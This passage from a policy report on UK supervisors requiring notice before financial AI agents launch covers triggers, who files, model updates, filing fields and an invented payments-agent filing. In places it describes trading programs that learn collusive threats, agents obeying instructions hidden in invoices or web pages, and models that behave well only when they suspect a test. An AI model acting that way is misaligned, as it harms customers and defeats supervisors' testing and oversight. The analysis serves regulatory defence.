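Trading algorithms may also learn to collude. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few traders had useful information about an asset and traded through programs that learned by trial and error which orders earned the most. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which earned them higher profits at other traders' expense. Market prices also reflected less of the informed traders' information.

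Two kinds of learning led the programs to trade as if they were colluding. In some markets, they learned something like a threat. If the price suggested that one of them had traded too aggressively, the others responded aggressively for a while, which made restraint the better choice. In other markets, the cause was poor learning. A program that lost money on a bold trade through bad luck stopped trying bold trades, even where they would have been profitable on average. When all the programs became too cautious in this way, they appeared to be colluding.

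A supervisor would struggle to detect either kind of collusion from one firm's notice, because the firm would truthfully report that its program maximises profit and does not communicate with competitors. Comparing notices from several firms could help detect collusion that comes from shared caution, because the supervisor might find that the main traders in one market used the same learning method. Collusion sustained by threats would be visible only in how the programs responded to one another, in the market or in a joint simulation.

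These results do not show that AI agents collude in real markets. The simulations used a few traders, which had a simple learning method and practised for a very long time in a market with fixed rules. The agents Robinhood's customers use run on large language models, which do not learn this way from one trade to the next.

The evidence on herding is more reassuring. Breeden has warned that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under strain, as reported in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Agents could do this by copying one another's trades. Hansen and Lee, two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested for such copying in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave language models a task that earlier researchers had set for people. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what others have done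 and decides whether to trade. A participant herds by ignoring the clue and following the crowd.

The models relied on their own clues more than people had, and herded less. If agents behaved this way in practice, they might make some bubbles less likely. But the result depended partly on the instructions. By explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit, the researchers could get them to herd when following the crowd was the profitable choice. A supervisor may therefore learn more from the exact instructions a firm gives its agent than from a general description of its strategy.

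The experiment did not test whether agents running on the same model would all sell at once without copying anyone, which may be the larger danger. Its participants received separate clues, but such agents might all read the same news. Both studies also predate the models that firms were using in late 2026.

Gong's framework links systemic risk to shared infrastructure and also considers how much agents differ from one another and how directly their decisions turn into orders. A supervisor who looks at one firm at a time cannot judge how similar that firm's agents are to other firms' agents.

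### Three groups of harm

The harms in these cases and experiments fall into three groups, according to when a supervisor could see them coming.

| Visible in one firm's filing | Visible only when many filings are combined | Visible only in operation |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic stop on Knight's router | Many agents running on one model or reading the same data | Knight's missed server |
| No limit on the value of a Citigroup basket | Traders in one market using the same learning method | Citigroup's mistyped order and its disabled control |
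| Power to give away a whole crypto holding | Large total sums under the control of similar agents | Malicious web pages, and agents the bank did not launch |
| Power to read strangers' web pages and pay new recipients | | Threats that trading programs learn to make |

Accidents often combine a weakness from the left-hand column with a trigger from the right. At Citigroup the trigger was a typing mistake, which no supervisor could have predicted, but a limit on the basket would have made it harmless. Advance notice is therefore more useful for limiting the size of accidents than for preventing mistakes. Supervisors can also check whether a limit exists far more easily than they can predict how an AI agent will go wrong.

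The middle column has the weakest evidence. It rests on theory and simulation, and none of the documented losses above came from many firms relying on the same AI model. Filings also have the fewest substitutes here, since a careful bank can discover that its own limits are missing but not which model its competitors use. Even so, a count of firms that share a model would not show whether their agents behave alike.

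Supervisors need live monitoring for the failures in the right-hand column, and Aldridge and colleagues note that systems that keep learning complicate traditional validation. A filing can still shorten an accident. While Citigroup was selling shares, the desk responsible for monitoring the trades was phoning colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. At Knight, staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and tried to repair the router while it was still trading. A form requiring Knight to state who could switch off the router, and when they should do so, would have made it decide before 1 August.

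## Which agents should trigger a notification, who should file it, and when again?

The best trigger for a notification duty is probably what an AI agent may do and how hard its actions are to undo, rather than the technology it uses or whether a person approves each step. The firm that deploys an agent is usually best placed to file, but consumers will also use personal agents from technology companies that financial supervisors do not oversee. After launch, a duty to report every change would overwhelm supervisors with notices, but one limited to material changes could miss a long series of small ones. No supervisor appears to have settled these questions for AI agents, so the closest guides are rules written for other purposes.

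### Six possible triggers

A technology test might cover every system that runs on a large language model. Firms could apply it quickly, but it would cover chatbots that only draft emails and exclude the simple rules-based agent in the OCC's example, which can initiate transactions. It would also soon be out of date. Mills expects firms to mix several kinds of model by 2030, possibly including some that combine machine learning with formal logic.

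A trigger based on model capability would instead miss agents of limited ability, however widely they are used. In March 2026, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators coordinate, published four scenarios for AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the DRCF saw the most acute near-term risk in the scenario where agents of limited ability spread everywhere.

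An activity test would cover agents that make payments, arrange loans or give investment advice. The UK already regulates finance by activity, whatever technology a firm uses, so firms know the categories. But banks have been automating payments for decades, so an activity test alone cannot distinguish an AI agent from a standing order.

Under a delegated-authority test, notification would depend on which actions an agent may take and how much money it may commit. The firm sets these limits, so it knows them before launch, and a supervisor can check them against the system's actual permissions. The trigger would need a list of actions as well as an amount, because an agent could cause harm without moving any money, for example by rejecting insurance claims or closing accounts.

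Agents allowed to move the same amount of money can differ in how easily their actions can be reversed. Mills expects retail firms to automate most where tasks are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on high-value actions. "Easy to reverse" is hard to define. A firm can move money back between a customer's own accounts, but that does not restore a year's interest lost because the transfer broke a fixed-term deposit. A workable test might be whether the firm could undo the action by itself, in full and at no cost to the customer. A payment to a stranger would fail this test because the firm would need the stranger to return the money.

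Agents that take only small actions can still have a large effect if many people use them. UK consumers keep about £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and Mills thinks that agents working for individual customers could, in theory, move savings between accounts continuously. If they moved 1% of that money, £3 billion would change accounts. But a firm rarely knows at launch how many people will use its agent, so it would be better to require it to file later, before it enrolls more than a set number of customers.

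A sensible duty would combine these tests. An agent's activity could determine whether it is in scope, and its authority and the reversibility of its actions could determine whether it needs a notice at launch. The scale test could bring in services that start small and grow later. A call-in power could let regulators require notice in the rare case that fits none of the tests.

A trigger that is too broad might also lead firms to shelve some useful small projects rather than file for each one. UK Finance (2025), a trade body with 300 member firms, told the DRCF that agents could make financial services safer and more personal.

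### Two scales of autonomy

Autonomy, the remaining test, is less simple than it looks because British regulators already have two scales for it. Mills ranks systems by what is left for the human to do, while the DRCF ranks them by what the AI does.

| Level | Mills: the human's role | Mills's example | DRCF: the AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who uses AI as a tool | Summarises product terms | Tool, with no initiative or memory |
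| 2 | Collaborator, who plans and acts with the AI | Compares savings products with the user | Assistant, which plans a few steps but leaves execution to the user |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives guidance while the AI leads | Builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Operator, which handles a bounded task from start to finish once authorised |
| 4 | Approver, who authorises key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval | Collaborator, which starts and coordinates longer work with minimal approval |
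| 5 | Observer, who monitors the AI as it acts within set limits | Carries out approved actions and logs them | Autonomous actor, the most independent level |

The labels are easy to confuse. "Operator" means a person at the bottom of Mills's scale but a fairly independent AI in the middle of the DRCF's, so a firm that ticked "operator" on a form could mean either.

The levels do not match either. A duty that began at level 4 of Mills's scale would cover an agent that prepares a transfer and waits for the customer to approve it, while one that began at level 4 of the DRCF's would cover only systems that were still largely theoretical in March. The FCA belongs to the DRCF and commissioned Mills, so it would have to choose a scale before setting a level in a rule.

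Mills uses his scale to show how benefits and risks change as people delegate more. He did not design it as a legal test. One product can also sit at several levels at once. For example, a customer might let an agent pay household bills without asking but insist on approving every investment.

Some risks also appear well before an agent acts alone. Mills finds that the senior managers regime is effective up to level 3, but that dependence on a few AI suppliers already complicates operational resilience at level 1. With a trigger at level 5, supervisors would learn about the agents whose accountability is hardest to trace, but they would miss much of the growing reliance on shared models.

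### Why human sign-off is a weak dividing line

A notification exemption for every system that waits for a person's approval would cover many systems that aren't much safer than others, though firms would like it.

People often approve things without checking them. The trader behind Citigroup's 2022 flash crash overrode hundreds of warnings at once. Mills writes that oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust a model's output too readily. The DRCF worries about "consent fatigue", in which users who face constant requests start to approve them without thinking. An employee who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each.

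One approval can also cover several decisions, which the DRCF calls action bundling. A customer who taps "yes" to a better savings rate may have agreed to close one account, open another and transfer the whole balance.

Digital Watch explains that under UK data protection law, a reviewer with no real capacity to intervene does not count as a human in the loop when an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. This is a good principle but an awkward trigger for advance notice, because before launch no reviewer has approved or refused anything. A supervisor therefore has no record from which to judge whether the review is real.

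A more practical test is where approval takes place. An agent should count if it holds the credentials to make a payment and approval is just a setting in its own software, because someone can switch that setting off, as Robinhood's customers can. If the agent can only fill in a form, and a separate system pays after a person logs in and confirms, the agent cannot pay alone whatever its settings. An engineer can check which case applies on the day of launch. This test is narrower than ESMA's, under which approval makes no difference.

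Human sign-off should still lighten the notification duty somewhat, or firms would have less reason to keep a person involved. For example, a firm with a well-staffed approval process could send a shorter notice instead of being exempt.

### Splitting and adding up

Suppose a firm must file a notification for any agent allowed to move more than £1 million a day, and it wants an agent that can move £4 million. It could instead launch five agents with a daily limit of £900,000 each. Together they could move £4.5 million a day, and the firm would not have to notify the supervisor.

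Firms also have honest reasons to use several agents. Mills describes systems in which specialised agents divide a task and check one another's work. The insurer Allianz uses seven agents to process claims for spoiled food, according to Digital Watch. Under a rule that counts agents, regulators would need to decide whether Allianz's system counts as one agent or seven.

Defining an agent to include groups is part of the answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that would tie AI systems to identifiable people or companies. It defines an AI agent to include any copy the agent makes of itself and any system of several agents acting together. Under that definition, the five payment agents could count as one, with a limit of £4.5 million.

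The other part is an aggregation rule, which adds up separate amounts before comparing them with the threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add together those they know one customer made in a day. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. Under the SEC's large trader rule, adopted in 2011, anyone who trades 2 million listed shares or $20 million worth in a day must register. Traders must add up their trades across all the accounts they control, including those at different brokers.

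For AI agents, a rule that automatically counts a firm's agents together would work better than a ban on deliberate splitting. A firm with seven agents can nearly always give a technical reason for having seven, so a supervisor would struggle to prove that the firm wanted to avoid a filing.

It is hard to decide which agents to combine when applying the threshold. If the rule combined all agents that run on the same model, a firm could stay under the threshold by splitting its agents between two models. If it combined every agent in a company, a large bank would pass the threshold on the first day and then have to file even for trivial agents. Combining agents within a corporate group that do the same job or draw on the same pool of money seems to match the risk best. Firms would argue about what counts as the same job, but they'd have much less room to argue than if each agent had its own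 threshold.

The SEC's large trader rule counts trades that have already happened, so a large trader registers afterwards. A pre-deployment duty has to count how much money agents are allowed to move, because nobody knows before launch how much they will move. An agent without a cap would count for all the money in the accounts it can access, which gives firms a reason to set caps.

### Deployer, provider or broker?

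An agent usually involves several companies. A developer supplies the model, another company may build the agent around it, and a bank or broker deploys it. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem" because it makes responsibility for harm difficult to assign. The DRCF sees a role for model providers in monitoring and emergency controls, for system builders in adapting those controls to the setting, and for deployers in overseeing the agent while it runs.

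The deployer should normally file the notification, because it chooses the agent's purpose, customers and spending limits. If the deployer is a bank, its supervisor can already give it orders. The FCA also holds regulated firms responsible for AI systems they buy from outside, so they need to understand those systems anyway. But a deployer may know little about how a rented model works, and it cannot say which competitors rent the same one.

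The model's provider can answer those questions, but it does not know what each customer lets the model do. A provider with thousands of business customers might be able to report only that its model could be doing tasks as different as drafting letters and transferring pensions.

Model developers and banks could divide the work of filing as drug ingredient makers and drug makers do in the United States. An ingredient maker can send confidential details to the FDA in a "drug master file", and drug makers can cite the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. If the ingredient maker changes the file, it must tell every company that relies on it. Similarly, a model developer could file one description of each model with a financial supervisor, and each bank's notice could cite it. This would keep the developer's details confidential and save forty banks from repeating the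 same information. However, a developer outside financial regulation might refuse to file unless the law required it or its customers insisted.

Brokers and exchanges are well placed to file when they host the agent, as Robinhood does. They set the limits on its connection and can disconnect it. China makes brokers check their clients' reports before trading starts. But a broker sees only the orders that reach it, so a customer who runs one agent through three brokers will look like three smaller traders.

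Brokers also have a commercial interest in the answer. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, and his co-authors note that firms paid per transaction may have an incentive to support an agent that trades around the clock, because human customers have to work and sleep. Such a broker might not look hard for reasons to refuse an agent. The broker could safely handle the paperwork, but the supervisor should at least check a sample of the results.

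### Personal agents from technology companies

The hardest case is an agent that a consumer gets from a technology company and connects to an ordinary bank account. Neither the consumer nor the bank could usefully file the notification. That leaves the technology company, but it may not be subject to any financial supervisor.

The FCA says that some personal agents will need authorisation at launch and that others will come to need it later (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). It acknowledges that personalised context can make it harder to tell which agents need authorisation, presumably because a general answer may become advice when a model knows the user's salary and debts.

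Voluntary early notice has had mixed results. In October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to personal agents. A follow-up letter to ministers on 16 November, published by the DRCF, covered what regulators expect of companies that bring these agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's finding that some firms had engaged early and constructively, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The letter is the best available evidence that a duty to notify would improve on an invitation, though the quoted passage gives no numbers and does not name the firms that failed to engage early or openly.

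Parliament could impose a duty to notify without making every such company apply for authorisation. Under the UK's Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules even if the companies that carry it out are not authorised. Mills recommends preparing tools of this kind as risks emerge, and suggests that the FCA consider asking for direct powers under the regime. He does not propose using it for advance notice, but the Treasury could designate an activity such as offering UK consumers an agent that can move their money, and the resulting rules could include a duty to notify.

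Enforcement would be harder because the UK has no registry of companies that operate AI agents and no definition of an agent's identity. According to Mills, an agent that starts a payment therefore reaches the bank with no verified identity, so the bank cannot tell it from an impostor. Payment companies and business software firms are developing their own, incompatible verification methods. If banks could recognise agents reliably, they could refuse payments from those whose supplier had not filed. Blycha and colleagues go further and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

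Even that would miss some agents. A person with a little programming skill can run a home-made agent that logs in with her own password, and to the bank it will look like a customer who checks her savings rate very often. A notification duty could reasonably ignore her. If ten thousand people downloaded her program, it would be much harder to say whether she had become a supplier.

### When the model changes

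A notice can become inaccurate even if the deployer changes nothing. Many firms rent a model over the internet, and its provider may replace the version they use or withdraw an old one. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, as well as hundreds of smaller variants. The law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* warns that AI models update continuously rather than on a fixed schedule, so checking a model once, at deployment, is not enough.

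The simplest rule would make firms report every change, which leaves no room for judgement but produces far too many notices. If 200 firms each ran five agents and changed each one monthly, the supervisor would receive 12,000 notices a year. At half a day each, the low end of the PRA's estimate for a standard review of a supplier notice, reviewing them would occupy about 27 people full-time.

Most of that work would be wasted. Of the roughly 985 changes that Citigroup's traders made to their quote limits, only 31 raised a limit. A rule that covered only increases in what a system may do would have cut the notices by 97%. It would also let firms reduce an agent's powers immediately in an emergency.

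A material-change rule is meant to pick out the changes that matter, and its thresholds can be precise. Under EU rules from 2014 on the models banks use to measure credit risk, banks need approval for the largest changes, must give notice before using smaller ones, and include the smallest in a later report. One test for approval is whether the change would reduce the risk-weighted value of the affected loans by at least 15%. That value determines how much capital the bank must hold.

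No single number measures how much an AI agent has changed. Its permissions come closest, since a firm can say exactly when it adds a type of action, raises a limit or removes an approval step. A new model is harder to judge, because the agent can behave differently even if its permissions stay the same.

Firms could run the same set of tests on the old and new versions and report if the results differed by more than a set margin. The margin needs to allow for chance, because models can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. An agent that mishandles 2% of 500 test cases will fail about 10 on average, but the number will typically vary by around three from run to run. A rise from 10 failures to 14 could easily be chance, while a rise to 30 almost certainly isn't.

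Individual deployers may also be unable to tell that a change matters. Mills notes that when a widely used model changes, each firm may see only a marginal signal, too weak to prompt action. Forty banks could each decide in good faith that an update was immaterial, even if it made all forty agents slightly quicker to withdraw deposits from a troubled bank. Only the model's provider knows both about the update and who all the model's customers are. If the provider had a master file, a single amendment to it would let the supervisor ask all forty banks for test results.

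### Plans of permitted changes

The third option is to file a plan of permitted changes at the start, as some makers of AI medical devices do. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. It requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but if the system keeps learning after launch, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment.

For a financial agent, the plan might let the firm adopt newer versions of the same model as long as the agent's limits stay the same and the new version passes tests named in advance. This would suit routine updates better than either of the other rules, because the supervisor would read one plan instead of a dozen notices and the firm could install a safety fix without waiting.

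The plan depends on the provider letting the firm keep the old version long enough to test the new one. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get that promise from a large developer. If the provider forced an update, the lender could reduce the agent's spending limit until it finished testing, and a plan could require it to do so.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness | If the provider updates the model |
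|---|---|---|---|
| Notify every change | Needs no judgement | Thousands of trivial notices | The firm files each time, if it knows |
| Notify material changes | Fewer notices | The firm decides what is material | The firm files if its tests show a large difference |
| File a plan of permitted changes | Quick routine updates | Hard to write before the firm knows the product | The firm files only if the plan does not cover the update |

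None of these rules is enough if each version is compared only with the previous one. Suppose a firm must report any increase of more than 25% in an agent's daily limit, and it raises the limit by 10% every month. No single increase needs a notice, yet after a year the limit is more than three times as high. Medical devices have drifted in a similar way.

The solution is to compare the agent with the version in the last notice. The same firm would then have to file in the third month, when the limit would reach 133% of the original. The EU's rules for bank models also address the problem by forbidding banks to split one material change into several smaller ones. But small changes to an agent's instructions, tools and model may have no common unit in which to add them up. An annual notice that describes the whole agent afresh would limit how far the agent could change without being reported.

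### An illustration with three agents

The rule and three agents below are invented, and the thresholds are guesses. The rule covers any AI system that can move money, or start, change or end a financial contract, without a person confirming each action in a separate system.

- A supervised firm must file if its agents that do the same job may together commit more than £1 million a day.
- A supplier of personal agents that only move money between a consumer's own accounts must file before it has more than 10,000 users.
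- Filers must notify again before adding a type of action, raising the total limit by more than 25% since the last notice, or changing the model in a way that a filed plan doesn't cover. They also file a full new notice every year.

| | Support agent | Treasury agent | Savings-switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafts replies, which a bank's staff check and send | Moves up to £5 million a day of an insurer's own cash | Moves consumers' savings to accounts that pay more |
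| Mills's level | Collaborator | Observer | Observer |
| Trigger | Not met | Met at launch | Met before the 10,001st user joins |
| Filer | Nobody | The insurer | The technology company that supplies it |
| New model version | No notice | Notice, unless the plan covers it | Notice, unless the plan covers it |

The bank doesn't need to file a notice for the support agent as long as the agent only writes replies. If the bank later let it grant refunds of up to £50 in each of 25,000 conversations a day, the agent could refund up to £1.25 million a day, and the bank would have to file a notice before making the change. No single refund would worry a supervisor, but a fraudster who found a phrase that reliably produced one could use it thousands of times.

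The insurer could not avoid filing by splitting the treasury agent into six, because all six would do the same job. It could raise the limit to £6.25 million without a new notice. It would have to file again to let the agent pay suppliers as well as move cash between the insurer's own accounts, even if the limit stayed the same, because a payment to the wrong supplier is much harder to recover.

A single threshold won't suit every agent. If each customer let the savings agent move £15,000 a day, it would reach the £1 million limit with its 67th customer, and a start-up would have to file soon after launching. A user count is a fairer test for this agent because it only moves money between a customer's own accounts, so a mistake usually costs the customer some interest rather than their savings. A popular app could still grow from 2,000 users to 10,000 in a weekend, so the company would have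 to file early or pause sign-ups.

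## What information would let supervisors act early?

To act before an AI agent causes harm, a supervisor most needs to know what the agent may do without approval, which model it runs on and how quickly someone can stop it. Supervisors collect little of this under existing rules, although they get fairly good information about suppliers. Test results are useful but less reliable than they look, because an agent may behave differently once customers use it. Most proposals for registering agents are designed to trace harm to whoever is responsible, so a register would help a supervisor act early only if the supervisor could search it before harm occurs.

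### Six actions and the facts they need

A question belongs on a notification form if the answer could change what the supervisor does next. Before an agent causes harm, a supervisor has six main options.

| Action | Facts it needs |
|---|---|
| Ask the firm a question | What the agent may do, and who can answer |
| Require another test | The agent's tools, whose text it reads, and the tests the firm has already run |
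| Cap amounts | Current limits and expected volume |
| Delay the launch | The launch date, which actions nobody can reverse, and how long it takes to stop the agent |
| Warn other firms | The model and version behind every agent, with a contact at each firm |
| Plan for a shared outage | Suppliers, volume, and what happens when the model is unavailable |

Asking questions is the least burdensome early step for supervisors, and they can put the best questions on the notification form. If the form asks only for a general description of controls, a firm may send nothing but reassuring documents, as Knight Capital probably would have. A question about how much money an agent could pay out in an hour is harder to answer vaguely, because the firm has to give a number or admit that there is no limit.

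A supervisor can't judge whether an agent's payment cap is suitable without knowing how much the agent normally pays out. If an agent normally pays out £1.6 million a day, a daily cap of £1 million would leave customers' bills unpaid, while a cap of £50 million would hardly limit the damage from a fault.

To warn only the affected firms, a supervisor needs to know which model and version each firm uses. Suppose one bank discovers that a new version of a model obeys instructions hidden in invoices. With a list of this information, the supervisor could phone the 12 other affected firms that afternoon. Without the list, it would have to warn the whole industry, which would also tip off fraudsters.

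To prepare for an outage, supervisors most need to know what each bank will do if its model goes down. The bank might stop payments, queue them or switch to a backup model. Each bank knows its own plan, but only a supervisor could notice that 30 banks had all named the same backup, which might not be able to handle them all at once.

### Field by field

Ten fields would cover these actions, far fewer than the 53 in the UK's supplier notice. Supervisors already collect some of the information for most of the ten, though often only for trading or only on request.

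| Field | Closest existing source | What a filing about an agent would add |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | UK approval of senior managers; contact details on China's trading form | A link between that person and a particular agent |
| Purpose | EU AI Act register, from December 2027; trading strategies in China | Agents outside those rules, such as payment agents |
| Delegated authority and limits | Maximum order rates in China; trading limits in the EU, on request | What the agent may do alone, and the most money it may move |
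| Tools and accounts | The trading account in China | Everything else the agent can read or operate |
| Base model and version | Name, version and developer of trading software in China | The AI model underneath |
| Suppliers | EU registers, and UK registers from March 2027 | Suppliers that the firm considers immaterial |
| Test results | High-frequency traders in China; EU trading firms, on request | Tests of the whole agent, including attempts to trick it |
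| Monitoring | Instructions on human oversight in the EU AI Act register | Who or what watches the agent, and when |
| Stopping | High-frequency traders' contingency plans in China | Who can stop the agent, how fast, and when they last practised |
| Expected volume | Order rates and account size in China | Numbers of customers and payments |

The responsible person named on the form should be able to switch the agent off. A senior executive may be responsible for hundreds of systems, so the form also needs a contact who knows this agent.

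A stated purpose is useful only if it is specific. A supervisor who was told that an agent "pays invoices on the due date" could notice if it started buying shares, whereas "helps customers manage their money" would fit almost anything the agent did. The Shanghai exchange similarly compares traders' behaviour with the strategies they reported.

Delegated authority is the most important of the new fields, and Estonia's plan to give agents official identity codes with limited powers offers some useful wording for it. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* reports that an agent might, for example, be allowed only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit. A form could list these powers as boxes to tick.

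Fraud specialist Stephen T's *Response to Consultation*, a reply to the FSB's June consultation, also proposes recording "delegation depth", meaning whether an agent can create or instruct other agents and how long the chain can get. Firms may struggle to report this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that no method exists for determining when an agent has created another one. A firm could still give a reliable answer if it blocked the agent from creating others.

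Firms should state on the form where they enforce each limit. If the spending cap is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a fraudster or a simple error could lead the agent to exceed it. Stephen T recommends enforcing caps in separate software, such as the bank's payment system, which can refuse a payment whatever the agent's reasoning. The firm also needs to control who can change that software, since someone could otherwise raise the cap unnoticed.

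Even when a limit is well enforced, permission given at one moment may no longer be valid when the system acts. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, give the example of a trading system that sets money aside for an order and later treats the reservation as permission to trade, without checking the current price or risk limits. A supervisor should therefore ask which checks the system repeats immediately before each action.

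The list of tools should include every way the agent can pay. Under x402, a payment protocol started by the crypto exchange Coinbase, a website can answer an agent's request with a bill, which the agent can pay without asking anyone (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). If a bank capped its agent's bank transfers but overlooked such a channel, the limit it filed would be accurate but would do little to restrict the agent's total spending.

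If a firm uses AI to monitor its agent, it should also name the model behind that AI in the monitoring field. Stephen T warns that two systems built on similar models may miss the same fraud.

According to Stephen T, a firm stopping an agent must not only close the program but also cancel the agent's logins, its open sessions and the credentials of any agents it created, and should practise doing so against a time target. Many banks may not be ready for this. Stephen T cites a May 2026 survey by the software company Wolters Kluwer in which 34% of 230 American banking professionals named kill-switch procedures as the area of AI risk where their institution was least prepared.

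### A filing for an invented payments agent

The bank, the agent and all the numbers below are invented. The filing would fit on one page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Firm, agent and launch | Alder Bank; invoice agent; 1 March 2027 |
| Responsible person | Chief operating officer; daily contact is the head of business payments |
| Purpose | Reads small businesses' invoices and pays them on the due date |
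| Authority without approval | £2,000 a payment, £5,000 a day for each customer and £4 million a day in total. The customer approves the first payment to each new supplier in the banking app. |
| Prohibited actions | Borrowing, opening or closing accounts, changing its own limits, creating other agents |
| Enforcement of limits | The bank's payment system, outside the model |
| Tools and accounts | Can pay from business current accounts; can read accounting software and an invoice inbox |
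| Base model and version | Model A, version 4.1; the developer keeps old versions available for 60 days |
| Suppliers | Model A's developer, through a cloud company; an accounting software company. If the model fails, customers pay by hand. |
| Test results | Whole agent, 10 January 2027: 500 ordinary invoices, none paid wrongly; 200 fraudulent invoices, 3 paid |
| Monitoring | A second system, also on Model A, flags unusual payments; staff read the flags from 8am to 6pm on weekdays |
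| Stopping | Duty manager, within 5 minutes in office hours and 60 minutes at other times; last drill on 12 January 2027 |
| Expected volume | At launch, 2,000 customers and 4,000 payments a day worth £1.6 million; 10,000 customers by September |

Alder has capped payments in three ways, tested the whole agent and practised switching it off, but a supervisor who spent half an hour on the page could still find several problems.

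Supervisors should first ask about the three fraudulent invoices that the agent paid. Fraudsters often imitate a business's regular supplier and send an invoice with a new account number. Alder's customers approve the first payment to each new supplier, but the filing doesn't specify whether a familiar supplier with a new account number counts as new. If it doesn't, the agent could pay a fraudster without the customer seeing anything. Alder could fix this before launch by asking customers for approval whenever a supplier's account number changes.

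The 60-minute stopping time also gives limited reassurance, because it is counted only from when someone decides to stop the agent. If a fault began on a Friday night, nobody would read the flags until Monday morning, and the agent could use up its £4 million daily limit on both Saturday and Sunday. An automatic pause after £200,000 of payments in an hour would greatly reduce the possible loss. It would rarely interrupt normal business if payments were spread fairly evenly, since £1.6 million a day averages about £67,000 an hour.

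Alder's second system runs on the same model as the agent, so it may not flag a fraudulent invoice that the agent accepted. The supervisor could ask how many of the three fraudulent payments the second system flagged.

Finally, with 10,000 customers, Alder would expect to pay £8 million a day. That is twice its total limit, so it will have to raise the limit before September. Before then, the supervisor could ask to see results from the first months of real use.

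These questions require someone to read the form, but not to understand how Model A works. The time available for reading constrains any notification duty.

### How far to trust filed tests

Alder's 500 correct payments are limited evidence of reliability. An agent that got 0.6% of invoices wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing 500 tests in a row, and at 4,000 payments a day it would make about 24 wrong payments daily. The bank would have to run about 3,000 tests without a failure to rule out an error rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, and that result would apply only to invoices like those in the test.

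A perfect test score can also show less than the reader assumes. Tang and colleagues tested their control software for financial agents on 616 cases they had written themselves, and every decision matched the expected one. They explain that this shows the software follows its specification but is not independent evidence of safety. Without that explanation, "616 out of 616" on a filing would look like proof that the agent was safe. The form should therefore include fields for who wrote the test cases and what would have counted as a failure.

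Many tests examine the model instead of the agent. Chan and colleagues point out that testing before deployment does not account for what users and deployers add later, such as new tools or software that helps the model pursue a goal over many steps. A developer could truthfully report excellent results for a model that had never had access to a bank account. Alder's tests avoid this problem because they cover the whole agent, but Alder would need to repeat them if it gave the agent another tool.

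A model that can tell a test from real work could also behave well only in the test. During safety tests, some models have produced remarks that the situation might be a test. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, warn that greater autonomy raises the risk that a model will hide goals its developers did not intend, which would undermine even the most advanced testing.

A supervisor cannot tell from a good score how well a model would perform outside the test, because the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The firm that filed the score may not know either. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily misbehave when it believes a situation is real, and a test made of ordinary invoices may look much more like normal work than a staged safety test does.

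Tests of fixed limits avoid most of this problem. If Alder's payment system refuses every payment above £2,000, it will do so whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. A supervisor can therefore rely more on a test of the cap than on a test of the agent's judgement, and should be more willing to accept weak evidence about judgement when the cap is low.

Evidence from real use can later fill some of the gap. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that AI companies publish "model deployment cards" after each financial quarter, reporting how their models behaved in use, including how often they cheated on tasks and how often users tricked them into breaking their rules. A similar report from Alder, a month after launch, could compare the number of wrong payments with the test results. It would not prevent the first mistakes, but it would arrive in time to inform the decision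 on a higher limit.

### What providers disclose now

AI companies publish little of what a supervisor would need. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, based on public information and correspondence with developers. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries.

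Testing was among the worst-documented subjects. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

The information on control was somewhat better. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but documented none for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping them all. A bank with a faulty payments agent might have to either leave it running or also switch off the agent that answers customers' questions.

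Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave the safeguards to the customer. HubSpot's agents, for example, ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically can work in the background without approval. A supervisor therefore can't learn from the provider's documents how a particular firm has set up its agent, which is another reason to require the deployer to file a notification.

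Companies that published no test results may still have run the tests. They may keep results private for commercial reasons, and many would share them with a supervisor in confidence. The index also leaves out agents built for internal use or for a single field such as law, so a bank's own payments agent would not appear in it. Disclosure may have improved since the end of 2025.

Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied at all, and only four companies offered substantive comments. Academics can't compel companies to answer, and a supervisor that relied on voluntary replies might not do much better.

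### Identifiers, logs and registers

A filing describes an agent before launch, but a bank can't use it to identify which agent sent a particular payment request. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from.

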